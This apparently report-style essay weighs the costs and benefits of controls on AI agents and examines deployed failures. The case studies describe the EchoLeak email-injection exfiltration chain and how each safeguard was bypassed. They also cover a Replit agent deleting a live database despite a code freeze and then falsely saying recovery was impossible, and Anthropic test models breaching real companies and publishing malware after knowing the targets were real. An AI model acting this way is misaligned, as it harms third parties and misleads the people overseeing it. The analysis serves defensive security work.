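IBM also found that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Among all breached organisations, 60% didn't report applying access controls to AI models and data. The gap suggests that access controls help, but IBM may have worded the two questions differently, and the 60% probably includes companies with no AI systems to protect.

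Researchers get better evidence of cause and effect when they run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a control, as Hu and colleagues did with Twin Agent. But they counted completed and hijacked tasks, and the shop needs to know about money. It could run its own trial by randomly assigning each incoming email to an assistant with either strict or lighter controls. After 30 days, each version would have handled about 75,000 emails, enough to measure the difference in completed tasks to within about half a percentage point.

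That trial would reveal almost nothing about rare disasters. If strict controls cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 12% to 2%, the shop would most likely see no breach with or without them. A researcher would need to follow roughly 100 similar companies with strict controls and 100 without for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A company can therefore measure the cost of controls much more easily than the savings.

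### What insurers will cover

Insurers see claims from many companies and lose money if they misjudge a risk, so a lower premium for agents with a particular control would be better evidence that the control reduces risk than a vendor's report. Fortune (2025) describes a startup, AIUC, that hopes to offer this kind of pricing. Its framework combines audits, in which testers try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, with insurance priced according to how safe the agent is. AIUC's Kvist compares a passed audit to the airbags that get a driver a cheaper policy. He says only that such agents could get better terms, and his company has an interest in selling the insurance. Discounts that insurers still offered after several years of claims would be stronger evidence.

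Many insurers are still deciding what to exclude. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's note for policyholders, describes insurers moving away from policies that cover AI losses without mentioning AI. They are narrowing each type of policy separately, which can leave a company with no single policy that covers an AI incident in full. Fenwick also reports that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes policy wording, introduced a standard exclusion for general liability policies. The exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI.

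Insurers are increasingly asking US state regulators for permission to use this wording and two related exclusions, according to a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Other insurers write their own definitions, some of which name autonomous agents. A speaker quoted in Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* warned that the result could be "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role".

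The standard exclusion wouldn't affect a wrong refund, which isn't an injury or property damage. It might affect a leaked address, because general liability policies often count some invasions of privacy as personal injury. The shop could then lose cover it had before. A cyber policy might still pay, but Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers are unsure whether an autonomous AI system fits their definition of an attacker. The shop might also blame the model's developer, who might reply that the shop had set up the assistant badly. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that AIUC expects such disputes.

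Whether an insurer pays a claim may also depend on the controls in place. The insurer Chubb suggests that brokers ask which controls insurers expect and whether these are implicit conditions of cover. If they are, the shop could lose its entire claim over a missing access control, so the control's value goes beyond preventing incidents.

Few insurers sell cover for AI liability so far, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* names them all. One of them, Munich Re, pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, which might help if the assistant started misquoting the returns policy. Insurers' exclusions for AI show that they want to limit a risk they find hard to price, but not which controls reduce that risk.

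### Quicker approval and wider use

A company's security and legal staff might let an application out of testing sooner if they could see what it does and stop it. *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation*, an opinion article in the trade publication Infosecurity Magazine, argues that controls built in from the start speed up adoption. It gives plausible examples of risk, such as an agent that summarises job applications and has a scripting tool it could use to send data out. It includes no measurements of how long approval takes with and without controls.

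Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives, predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls (Gartner, 2025). The forecast doesn't separate these causes, so it would come true even if every cancelled project had excellent controls but cost too much. Gartner's announcement cites a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested, but the poll didn't cover cancellations.

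In a newer forecast, Gartner (2026) expects 40% of enterprises to demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps that they discover only after an incident. This figure doesn't support the earlier 40%, which counts projects rather than enterprises. A company that withdrew one of its 50 agents would count the same in the newer forecast as a company that withdrew all of them.

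Gartner also warns that heavy restrictions on simple agents slow delivery and lead staff to build tools that nobody oversees. It recommends matching controls to four levels of autonomy: agents that only read, agents that draft or advise, agents that act after approval, and agents that act alone. At the garden shop, an employee who had to file a request every time she wanted a long email summarised might paste it into a public chatbot. If shadow AI does make breaches more expensive, IBM's $670,000 figure is also an argument against controls that staff will avoid.

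The most detailed data on wider use come from McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. Its report *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) is based on an online survey of 1,719 people. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisations were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

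The share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at about 37%. Wider use of AI has therefore not yet led more companies to report a profit from it, which weakens the argument that control increases profit by helping AI spread. The survey counted any effect, however small, so profits from AI could still have grown at companies already in the 37%.

McKinsey's evidence for control comes from 92 respondents, about 6% of the total, who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's profit to AI and called its value significant. They were more likely than other respondents to say that their organisations had decided when a person must check a model's output. They also more often reported working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions.

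These "high performers" differed from the rest in many other ways. Nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others, and they spent more of their technology budgets on AI. Any of these differences could explain the profits. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a company that relies heavily on agents has more risks to manage. Each respondent both described the controls and estimated the profit, so an enthusiastic one may have overstated both.

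McKinsey may already have the data for a better test, because 552 people completed the survey in both 2025 and 2026. If companies that added controls in the first year reported larger gains in profit by the second, that would show that the controls came before the gains. It wouldn't rule out a third cause, such as a capable new manager who introduced controls and also cut costs.

### Access to regulated markets and large customers

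The strongest business argument for controls is that the law can require them. If a company may not sell a product without them, all its revenue from that product depends on them. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and protect it against attack. The provider must also show that the system meets these requirements before putting it on the market.

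Since these duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest, a company gains less by complying early. Emerging Europe argues that companies still can't put off preparing, because a company that can't list its AI systems in 2026 won't be able to document their compliance in 2027.

The duties give a seller of job-screening software a reason to build in controls, but they don't give the garden shop's assistant access to any new market, because it probably isn't high-risk. Since August 2026, the Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system. A notice to customers could meet that requirement without making refunds any safer.

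Standards can also become conditions of sale. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and an independent auditor can certify compliance. The certificate covers the management process, so a certified company could still run a refund tool that pays the wrong people. ETSI EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. New Business published a summary of the joint guidance in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends the ETSI standard for agents as well.

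Neither standard is itself a law, but a large buyer can require either in its contracts, as many do with older security standards. Auditors and consultants earn money from such requirements. Law firms also have an interest. Baker Donelson follows its summary of IBM's results with advice to invest in AI governance and an invitation to contact its data security team.

The fact that a requirement exists doesn't show that meeting it is profitable. Suppose a chain of garden centres would license the shop's assistant if the shop had a certificate. The licence would bring in $80,000 of profit a year, and the certificate would cost $30,000 a year to get and maintain. The shop gains $50,000 a year if the chain would otherwise have refused, and loses $30,000 a year if the chain would have signed anyway. A survey of certified companies couldn't settle whether the certificate makes the difference, because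 those companies may already be larger and better at winning contracts. A record of lost bids, with the buyers' reasons, would be more useful evidence for the shop.

### Customer trust

The Infosecurity Magazine article asserts that "trust is the outcome of visibility, control, and enforcement", mainly about organisations that need to trust their own agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which aren't selling a product, also write that oversight and transparency increase users' trust, but they offer no measurements to support this.

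Customers can respond only to what they notice. When a customer asks about her watering can, she sees how quickly the answer comes and later learns whether it was right, but she doesn't see the code that checks refunds. Some controls may annoy her, such as a filter that delays her email or a one-day wait for her money.

A customer would notice a breach. In IBM's data, lost business, detection and escalation together made up 63% of the cost of a breach, and 35% of shadow AI incidents damaged the organisation's reputation. These figures suggest that a failure of control can lose customers, but not that good control attracts them. IBM's breach costs already include the lost business, so a company that counted it under both smaller losses and customer trust would exaggerate the benefit of its controls.

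McKinsey's respondents did report that AI had improved customer satisfaction, but they were employees, and they were describing the use of AI rather than control over it. The shop could test the claim on its own customers. Staff would check unusual refunds for everyone, but the shop would tell only a random half of customers about the checks, then compare how often the two groups order again over the next six months.

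### A break-even calculation for the support assistant

Suppose the assistant earns the shop $600,000 a year before the costs of controls and incidents. At 5,000 emails a day, that is about 33 cents an email, the cost of 49 seconds of an employee's time at $24 an hour. The controls would cost $60,000 a year. They would also stop the assistant from completing some tasks. The shop assumes the same loss as for CaMeL, which completed 77% of benchmark tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended system.

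Controls pay if:

reduction in expected losses > cost of controls + earnings × (1 − share of utility kept)

For the shop, the right-hand side is:

$60,000 + $600,000 × (1 − 77/84) = $60,000 + $50,000 = $110,000

The controls therefore have to cut expected losses by more than $110,000 a year. Suppose the only serious risk is theft of the customer list, which would cost the shop $1.3 million, and the controls reduce the yearly chance from 12% to 2%. Expected losses fall from $156,000 to $26,000 a year, a reduction of $130,000, so the shop comes out $20,000 ahead.

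The next table changes only the share of utility that the controls preserve.

| Share of utility kept | Earnings lost | Loss reduction needed | Yearly result if losses fall by $130,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $60,000 | Gain of $70,000 |
| 91.7% (77/84) | $50,000 | $110,000 | Gain of $20,000 |
| 88.3% | $70,000 | $130,000 | Break-even |
| 50% | $300,000 | $360,000 | Loss of $230,000 |

The answer changes at 88.3%, about three percentage points below the original assumption. Both ends of the table are realistic, since Jacob and colleagues' narrow agents lost no utility at shopping and scheduling, while CaMeL kept only half of its utility when Hu and colleagues ran it on a weaker model. The choice of design can therefore affect the business case more than the $60,000 cost of the controls.

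The assumed cost of a breach matters just as much. The controls lose money if the theft would cost less than $1.1 million, and at $500,000 they lose the shop $60,000 a year. If the owner used IBM's average of $4.99 million, they would appear to gain her $389,000. IBM also puts the cost of each stolen record of customers' personal data at $192, which comes to $7.68 million for the shop's 40,000 customers, nearly 13 times what the assistant earns in a year. IBM's averages come from companies that may have little in common with a garden shop, and someone defending a security budget could choose whichever average gives the result they want.

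The other claimed benefits can be added to the same calculation. The contract with the garden centres would add $50,000 a year if it depended on the controls. Approval one month sooner would bring in up to $50,000 once. But controls take time to build. If they delayed the launch by three months, the shop would lose up to $150,000 of earnings, which its $20,000 annual gain would take more than seven years to recover.

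An owner might still reasonably buy controls that lose money on average, because a $1.3 million loss could bankrupt the shop. People insure their houses for the same reason, although most pay more in premiums than they ever claim.

### Harm outside the company's accounts

The calculation includes only the shop's own losses. If a leaked address let a customer's violent former partner find her after she had moved to escape him, she would bear most of the harm, and the shop might pay nothing. Fines and lawsuits make companies pay for part of such harm, but IBM found that organisations paid a regulatory fine in only about one in five shadow AI incidents. Companies can also recover some of their own losses by raising prices. IBM's report first studied how much of their breach costs they pass on to customers in its 2025 edition.

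Suppose the controls would save the shop $80,000 a year and its customers another $60,000. The total saving of $140,000 exceeds the $110,000 that the controls cost in money and lost utility, so they are worthwhile overall. But the shop itself would lose $30,000 a year by adopting them, so an owner who looked only at profit would leave them out.

Arguing for controls on the basis of profit is risky, because an owner who adopts them to make money has a reason to drop them once they appear unprofitable. Rules such as the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply whether or not compliance is profitable, which is one reason to have them.

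Controls can also delay customers, and the shop's accounts don't show the time they lose. An honest email may get stuck in a filter, or an unusual question may have to wait for an employee. A full comparison would have to weigh these delays against the harm that the controls prevent.

### Resilience ahead of efficiency

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency, and they don't promise that control will pay. Their advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with the commercial promise that a controlled agent can take on more valuable work, because valuable work often involves money or personal data.

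Suppose $150,000 of the assistant's $600,000 comes from answering general questions about products and the returns policy, and the other $450,000 requires access to orders or refunds. If the shop followed the advice literally, it would give up that $450,000. The remaining assistant would need much less protection because it would have no customer records to leak and couldn't issue refunds. The advice therefore leads to a smaller, cheaper application rather than a profitable one with elaborate controls.

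The agencies also suggest looking for alternatives to agents, such as simplifying a repetitive process or eliminating it. Gartner similarly said in 2025 that many uses sold as agentic don't require an agent. The break-even calculation leaves out such alternatives because it compares the controlled assistant only with a less controlled version. After subtracting lost utility, the cost of controls and the remaining expected losses, the controlled assistant is worth $464,000 a year. If an online returns form and a parcel-tracking page would save the shop more than that, it should build those instead.

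The agencies wrote for governments and operators of critical infrastructure as well as for ordinary companies. A failed power grid does far more damage than a failed refund queue, so a garden shop can reasonably accept more risk than the agencies advise. It could also treat refunds of up to $20 as low-risk, since it holds each one for a day and caps the total, and raise the limit as evidence accumulates. The shop would then pay for the controls from the first day but receive most of the $600,000 only after the assistant had handled thousands of cases without an error.

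## Why the principles fall short in deployed systems

The break-even calculation assumed that the shop's controls would work as designed. Several companies have found that their own controls failed or covered the wrong thing. Microsoft let strangers' emails reach a model that could also read confidential files, and Replit gave a coding agent control over a customer's live data. Anthropic relied on a sandbox that had an open internet connection. Air Canada had to pay for a chatbot's wrong answer, although nobody had attacked the chatbot.

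### Outside email next to private files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and chat history. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them an email, and Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential documents. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make Copilot pass private data to an outside server when an employee later asked it a question. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes four safeguards that failed to stop the attack:

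- A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. The email read like a request to the employee and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing a link.
- The browser loaded images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from any address, so the data could leave through it.
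- Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer. The email included a request never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out.

Microsoft had applied all four after putting a stranger's text and the company's secrets into the same prompt. NCC Group advises developers to treat any model that reads text from an attacker as the attacker's agent. By that standard, Copilot should have been trusted no more than the sender of the email, but it had an employee's access to the company's files.

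Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real customer. But Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no Copilot setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack.

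After the disclosure, Microsoft began stripping certain links and images from outside email. It also reportedly let customers exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work. Reddy and Gujral recommend going further, but one of their proposals is weaker than they suggest. They call for a hard separation between trusted and untrusted text, but they would create it by tagging the untrusted text and instructing the model not to obey it, and the model may obey it anyway. Their proposal to control access according to where data came from is stronger, because code can enforce it.

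A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another leak in the business version of Copilot. This one required an employee to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which carried the attacker's instructions. A safeguard neutralised dangerous output only after the browser had started to display it, and the data left through Bing's image search, another approved Microsoft service. Microsoft has fixed this leak too. In both cases, an outsider's instructions reached a model with an employee's access, and the data could leave through an approved service, so the first repairs probably closed particular routes without removing this combination.

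Other companies had made the same mistake. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short comment on Ravia's article, Willison (2025) notes that similar attacks had already worked on a dozen products.

### Too much access and a recovery nobody trusted

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from users' descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

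Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. But the freeze existed only in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it. Replit also used one database for both testing and live data, so commands the agent ran while experimenting could destroy real records. SaaStr admits its team had never considered that testing and live data might share a database.

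After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025). In a post quoted by The Stack, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had backups and a one-click restore. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A model without that information can easily give a confident but wrong answer, and Lemkin might have believed it and given up on recovering the data.

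Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund, NDTV reports. Over the following weekend, Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes, and gave the agent access to the documentation. Replit's current documentation page, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, states that its automatic snapshots include connected databases. SaaStr welcomed these changes but argued that users still couldn't enforce a true code freeze.

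Such deletions are fairly common among the incidents that companies make public. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. According to RIAMO's Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. It recorded actual damage in 137 cases, 65 of them deletions, so at least 51 of the 188 advertised cases had no recorded damage.

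In nearly all the cases, the agent could use a command line or a code repository and didn't ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands. In April 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups within seconds, despite instructions meant to prevent this. Cyera, which sells AI security products, estimates that mandatory human approval of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. That estimate seems optimistic, since most testers in Anthropic's approval study let the dangerous command through. Backups that the agent has no permission to delete protect the data even when a reviewer misses a dangerous command.

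### A sandbox with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a failure in tests of its models' hacking skills. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment, and neither company had noticed.

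Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. In four runs, it broke into that company's systems. It collected passwords and keys and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems.

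An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Opus 4.7 had also recognised in every run that its target was real, but it kept going.

The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the incidents. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs, and promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on its suppliers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident database, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted AI training and reorganised.

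Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. The open connection explains how the models got out, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards used on its released products. It says those safeguards would have blocked this behaviour, but offers no test results to support this.

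Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem. Only six of the 141,006 runs led to a breach, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Testing the sandbox itself would have been quicker. Before each run, a script could try to reach an outside website and cancel the run if it succeeded. The garden shop could run a similar script every morning that tries to contact a forbidden address and to refund another customer's dummy order, and keeps the assistant off if either attempt works.

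A similar escape affected an ordinary business in October 2026. WorkOS, which provides infrastructure for software developers, discovered that someone had taken customer records from an internal sales tool. A security researcher then came forward and said that his AI agent had left its sandbox during hacking tests and reached WorkOS by accident, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). WorkOS listed four gaps in its own security that had let the agent in.

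The agent first got into the tool on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS noticed the unusual number of queries that day, traced them and removed public access to the tool. Its monitoring caught the bulk copying but missed the five days of quieter access before it. An hourly lookup limit, like the one proposed for the shop, would also miss an intruder who reads only a few records an hour.

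### A wrong answer without an attacker

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), airline employees later told him that he couldn't. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall.

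The British Columbia tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the two fares, Mondaq reports. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. Moffatt used the chatbot in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it probably didn't rely on a large language model. The legal reasoning still applies to newer chatbots, because the tribunal held the airline responsible for information on its website whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

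Access rules would not have helped Moffatt, because the chatbot disclosed no private data and called no dangerous tool. A stop button would not have helped either, because nobody at the airline knew anything was wrong. Even the link to the correct policy didn't prevent the mistake. The airline could have used ordinary code to display the fare rules word for word, which is a version of the action selector pattern, or tested the chatbot's answers against those rules.

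Errors like this can cost as much as a breach. Suppose the garden shop's assistant answers 1,000 questions a day about returns, and 1% of its answers wrongly cost a customer a $38 refund. That is $380 a day, or $138,700 a year, which is more than the $130,000 the shop hoped its security controls would save in breach losses. Customers would bear most of the cost, since few people go to a tribunal over $38.

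### The gap between research designs and products

Some of the designs that would have stopped EchoLeak had already been proposed. In a sponsored article for SC Media in August 2026, a Sophos employee claimed that no mainstream agent harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern. He named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Most of these are coding tools, and none is from OpenAI. Sophos sells security products, so it benefits if readers think they can't wait for better agents.

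The claim may also be too broad if it covers every product with a similar design. Microsoft's FIDES resembles the dual LLM pattern, and Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed version of it, though a single deployment doesn't show that the design is mainstream.

The large suppliers mostly ship other protections, such as Microsoft's marking and screening of outside text and OpenAI's instruction ranking. Anthropic's auto mode and Google's open-source support agent come closer to the research designs. Claude Code also includes a sandbox enforced by the operating system, but users have to switch it on, according to SC Media.

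Cost and lost utility explain part of the gap. CaMeL costs more to run than an ordinary agent and completes fewer tasks. Xiang and colleagues describe similar problems with PFI, a defence that replaces untrusted text with placeholders. The model may struggle to act on a result it can't read, and some tasks require the hidden text. SC Media's author recalls trial projects that failed because their agents were too restricted to be useful.

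Actual attacks have also put little pressure on suppliers so far. The same author concedes that the best-known examples are still demonstrations by researchers. He cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. That increase doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

A company with a narrow application can build sealed tools itself without waiting for the suppliers. In this design, which a writer in SC Media recommends, a separate process holds the password and makes the call, and the agent chooses only the tool and its parameters. He found no single project that offers this in full, but the shop's refund tool already works this way. The shop's developers can write it in an afternoon because they know what a refund is, whereas the supplier of a general-purpose agent doesn't know what its customers will connect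 to it.

### Safe components in unsafe combinations

EchoLeak needed both a service that fetches previews for Microsoft Teams and a list of approved image sites, each harmless by itself. Varonis likewise describes each of SearchLeak's three flaws as manageable alone. Syed and colleagues note more generally that agent failures often cross the boundaries between components, so they also tend to cross the boundaries between the teams that review those components.

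The number of tool combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools require ten separate reviews, but they form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the three powers in the lethal trifecta can be spread across two or three tools. An eleventh tool adds 10 pairs and 45 groups of three. Nobody will review them all by hand. The shop could instead label each tool by whether it reads outsiders' text, reads private data or sends anything out, and have code refuse to load any set of tools that covers all three. This works only if the labels are right. A reviewer might well have labelled the Teams service as a tool that displays previews, without realising that it could send data out.

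NCC Group's testers often find that a single model can call every function in an application, regardless of what it has just read. They also find applications that check permissions separately for each function, so one forgotten check leaves that function open to anyone. They recommend that the surrounding code attach the user's login session to every call the model makes. If a developer forgets to attach it, the call fails, which follows the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults.

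### Convenient defaults and unapproved agents

Replit's customers included people who had never managed a database, and the default gave them a single database for both development and production. Separating the two can't have been very hard, since Replit began doing it within days. A more likely explanation for the default is that new customers notice immediately whether a product is easy to use, but notice a missing safeguard only after an accident. Suppliers compete on first impressions, and safe defaults can make a product more frustrating at first. According to an article in SC Media, sandboxing is off by default in most agent harnesses.

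CISA's programme was supposed to make suppliers responsible for the security of what they ship. Responsibility is harder to assign with agents because customers assemble their own mix of tools.

Employees can also assemble such a mix without telling their employer. Suppose someone at the garden shop installs a browser assistant to summarise long emails. The assistant reads messages from strangers and can use any website where she is logged in, including the screen where she approves refunds above $50. An instruction injected through an email could make it press the approval button, and the log would record the approval under her name. The shop's human control point would have failed even though the assistant the shop designed was not at fault.

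The shop could forbid such tools, but judging by IBM's breach data, staff often use them anyway. A more reliable measure is to require something a browser assistant can't supply, such as a tap on a physical security key for each large refund. The shop could also offer an approved summarising tool with no access to the refund screen, which would remove much of the temptation to use unapproved ones.

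Syed and colleagues describe a similar problem within approved projects. A company tests an agent for a low-risk task, such as drafting text for a person to review, then keeps the same safeguards when it gives the agent work with serious consequences. They attribute this partly to companies deploying agents faster than they assess the risks.

### Losses that fall on other people

Anthropic's test models harmed companies that had no connection with Anthropic. Mythos 5 took credentials from a security company it hadn't targeted, after that company's scanner automatically installed the program from PyPI.

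Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI has told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and expects to spend months reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. India's national cybersecurity agency reported that agents from AI developers had accessed business records, including personal data. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, none of the affected Indian organisations had detected the access themselves. An unnamed official said the damage was limited because the developers had found the activity and warned of it in time.

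These organisations depended on the developers to look for the problem and admit it. A developer that reviews its logs thoroughly may have to notify a hundred angry companies that it might otherwise never have heard from. Anthropic and OpenAI did look, and their disclosures have brought them embarrassment and attention from governments. Without a duty to search and report, a less careful developer has a good reason not to look.

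The victims were sometimes partly at fault. In one Indian case, agents found passwords stored as plain text, and Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and pages that didn't require a login. Fixing those weaknesses would protect a company against human attackers too.

### What the label guarantees

Any company can describe its product as secure by design. In May 2024 CISA invited software companies to sign a voluntary pledge with seven goals, such as reducing default passwords and making it easier for customers to install security updates. The pledge was not legally binding, and the companies chose how to measure and report their progress. It predates most agents, and none of its goals deals specifically with language models, so a company could meet all seven and still build an assistant that processes strangers' email and confidential files together.

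NCC Group finds that many organisations confuse secure design with guardrails that filter a model's input and output. A supplier could therefore sincerely call a product "secure by design" when its main protection is a classifier. NCC Group sells security testing and so benefits from this finding, but the EchoLeak vulnerability supports it.

Syed and colleagues propose a six-phase development framework that requires evidence at each phase, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether it leads to safer agents.

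Public accounts of failures could help buyers compare suppliers, but most leave out important details. Manifold, a security company, examined 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. Companies took a median of 70 days after the first harmful action to disclose an incident, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. They fully explained the root cause in only 24% of the incidents and named the exact model and version in 12%. WorkOS was faster, disclosing its incident eight days after the first confirmed access.

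A buyer learns more from a narrow claim than from the label. An independent tester can try to disprove a claim such as "No outside email can reach a model that also reads confidential files." If the supplier agrees to put the claim in the contract, it also loses money if the claim is false. The garden shop could ask its model provider for few such promises, but it could promise its own customers that no email can cause the assistant to disclose another person's order.

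### Whether the principles failed or nobody applied them

Defenders of secure by design can reply that these failures don't count against the principles, because the companies didn't follow them. This reply fits some of the cases much better than others.

| Case | Missing measure | Would it have prevented the harm? | Cost of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate test and live databases | Yes | Low, since Replit started within days |
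| WorkOS | No public access to the internal sales tool | Probably | Low |
| Anthropic | A test of the sandbox before each run | Very probably | Low |
| EchoLeak | No outside text in a prompt with private files | Yes | High, since employees want answers that draw on both |
| Air Canada | Accurate answers | Yes | Depends on how many subjects the chatbot covers |

The Replit case fits the reply best, because least privilege and fail-safe defaults would each have kept an experimenting agent away from live data. Engineers were separating test systems from live ones long before coding agents existed. The WorkOS case is similar, at least for the sales tool.

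EchoLeak fits only partly, because Microsoft had ignored least privilege but had applied defence in depth, and four layers failed together. If each layer independently stopped nine attacks in ten, only one attack in 10,000 would get past all four. That calculation assumes attacks sent at random, but Aim Labs' researchers worked on one safeguard until they found a gap, then moved on to the next. Extra layers make more work for a patient attacker, but they don't multiply the protection in this way.

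Applying least privilege fully would also have changed the product Microsoft was selling. An employee who asks Copilot to prepare her for a meeting with a supplier wants it to read both the supplier's emails and her company's notes. A system like FIDES could let the model read both but block it from sending anything out. That would have stopped the leak, but a false statement in the supplier's email could still have ended up in her briefing.

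Anthropic's case is the hardest to classify. Its staff understood isolation, had planned for it and believed they had it, but they hadn't tested it. If this and every other breach is treated as a failure to apply the principles, no breach can count against them. A fairer test would follow systems whose owners had verified a specific measure, and count the failures that measure was supposed to prevent. Jacob and colleagues did this in the laboratory, where no attack got through their restricted channel. Incident reports can't provide such a count because they leave out the systems where nothing went wrong.

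The case also shows that a system can be controllable without anyone controlling it. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its models' actions, and the evaluations stopped the same day it decided to stop them. The system was controllable throughout by the ISO/IEC definition, but for about three months nobody used that control because nobody was looking. Advice that skilled organisations repeatedly fail to follow is incomplete, even if it is correct. It should include a way to check whether they have followed it.

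The reply doesn't apply to the Air Canada case. Even with the least possible privilege, a complete log and a working stop button, the airline's chatbot would still have given Moffatt the wrong answer.
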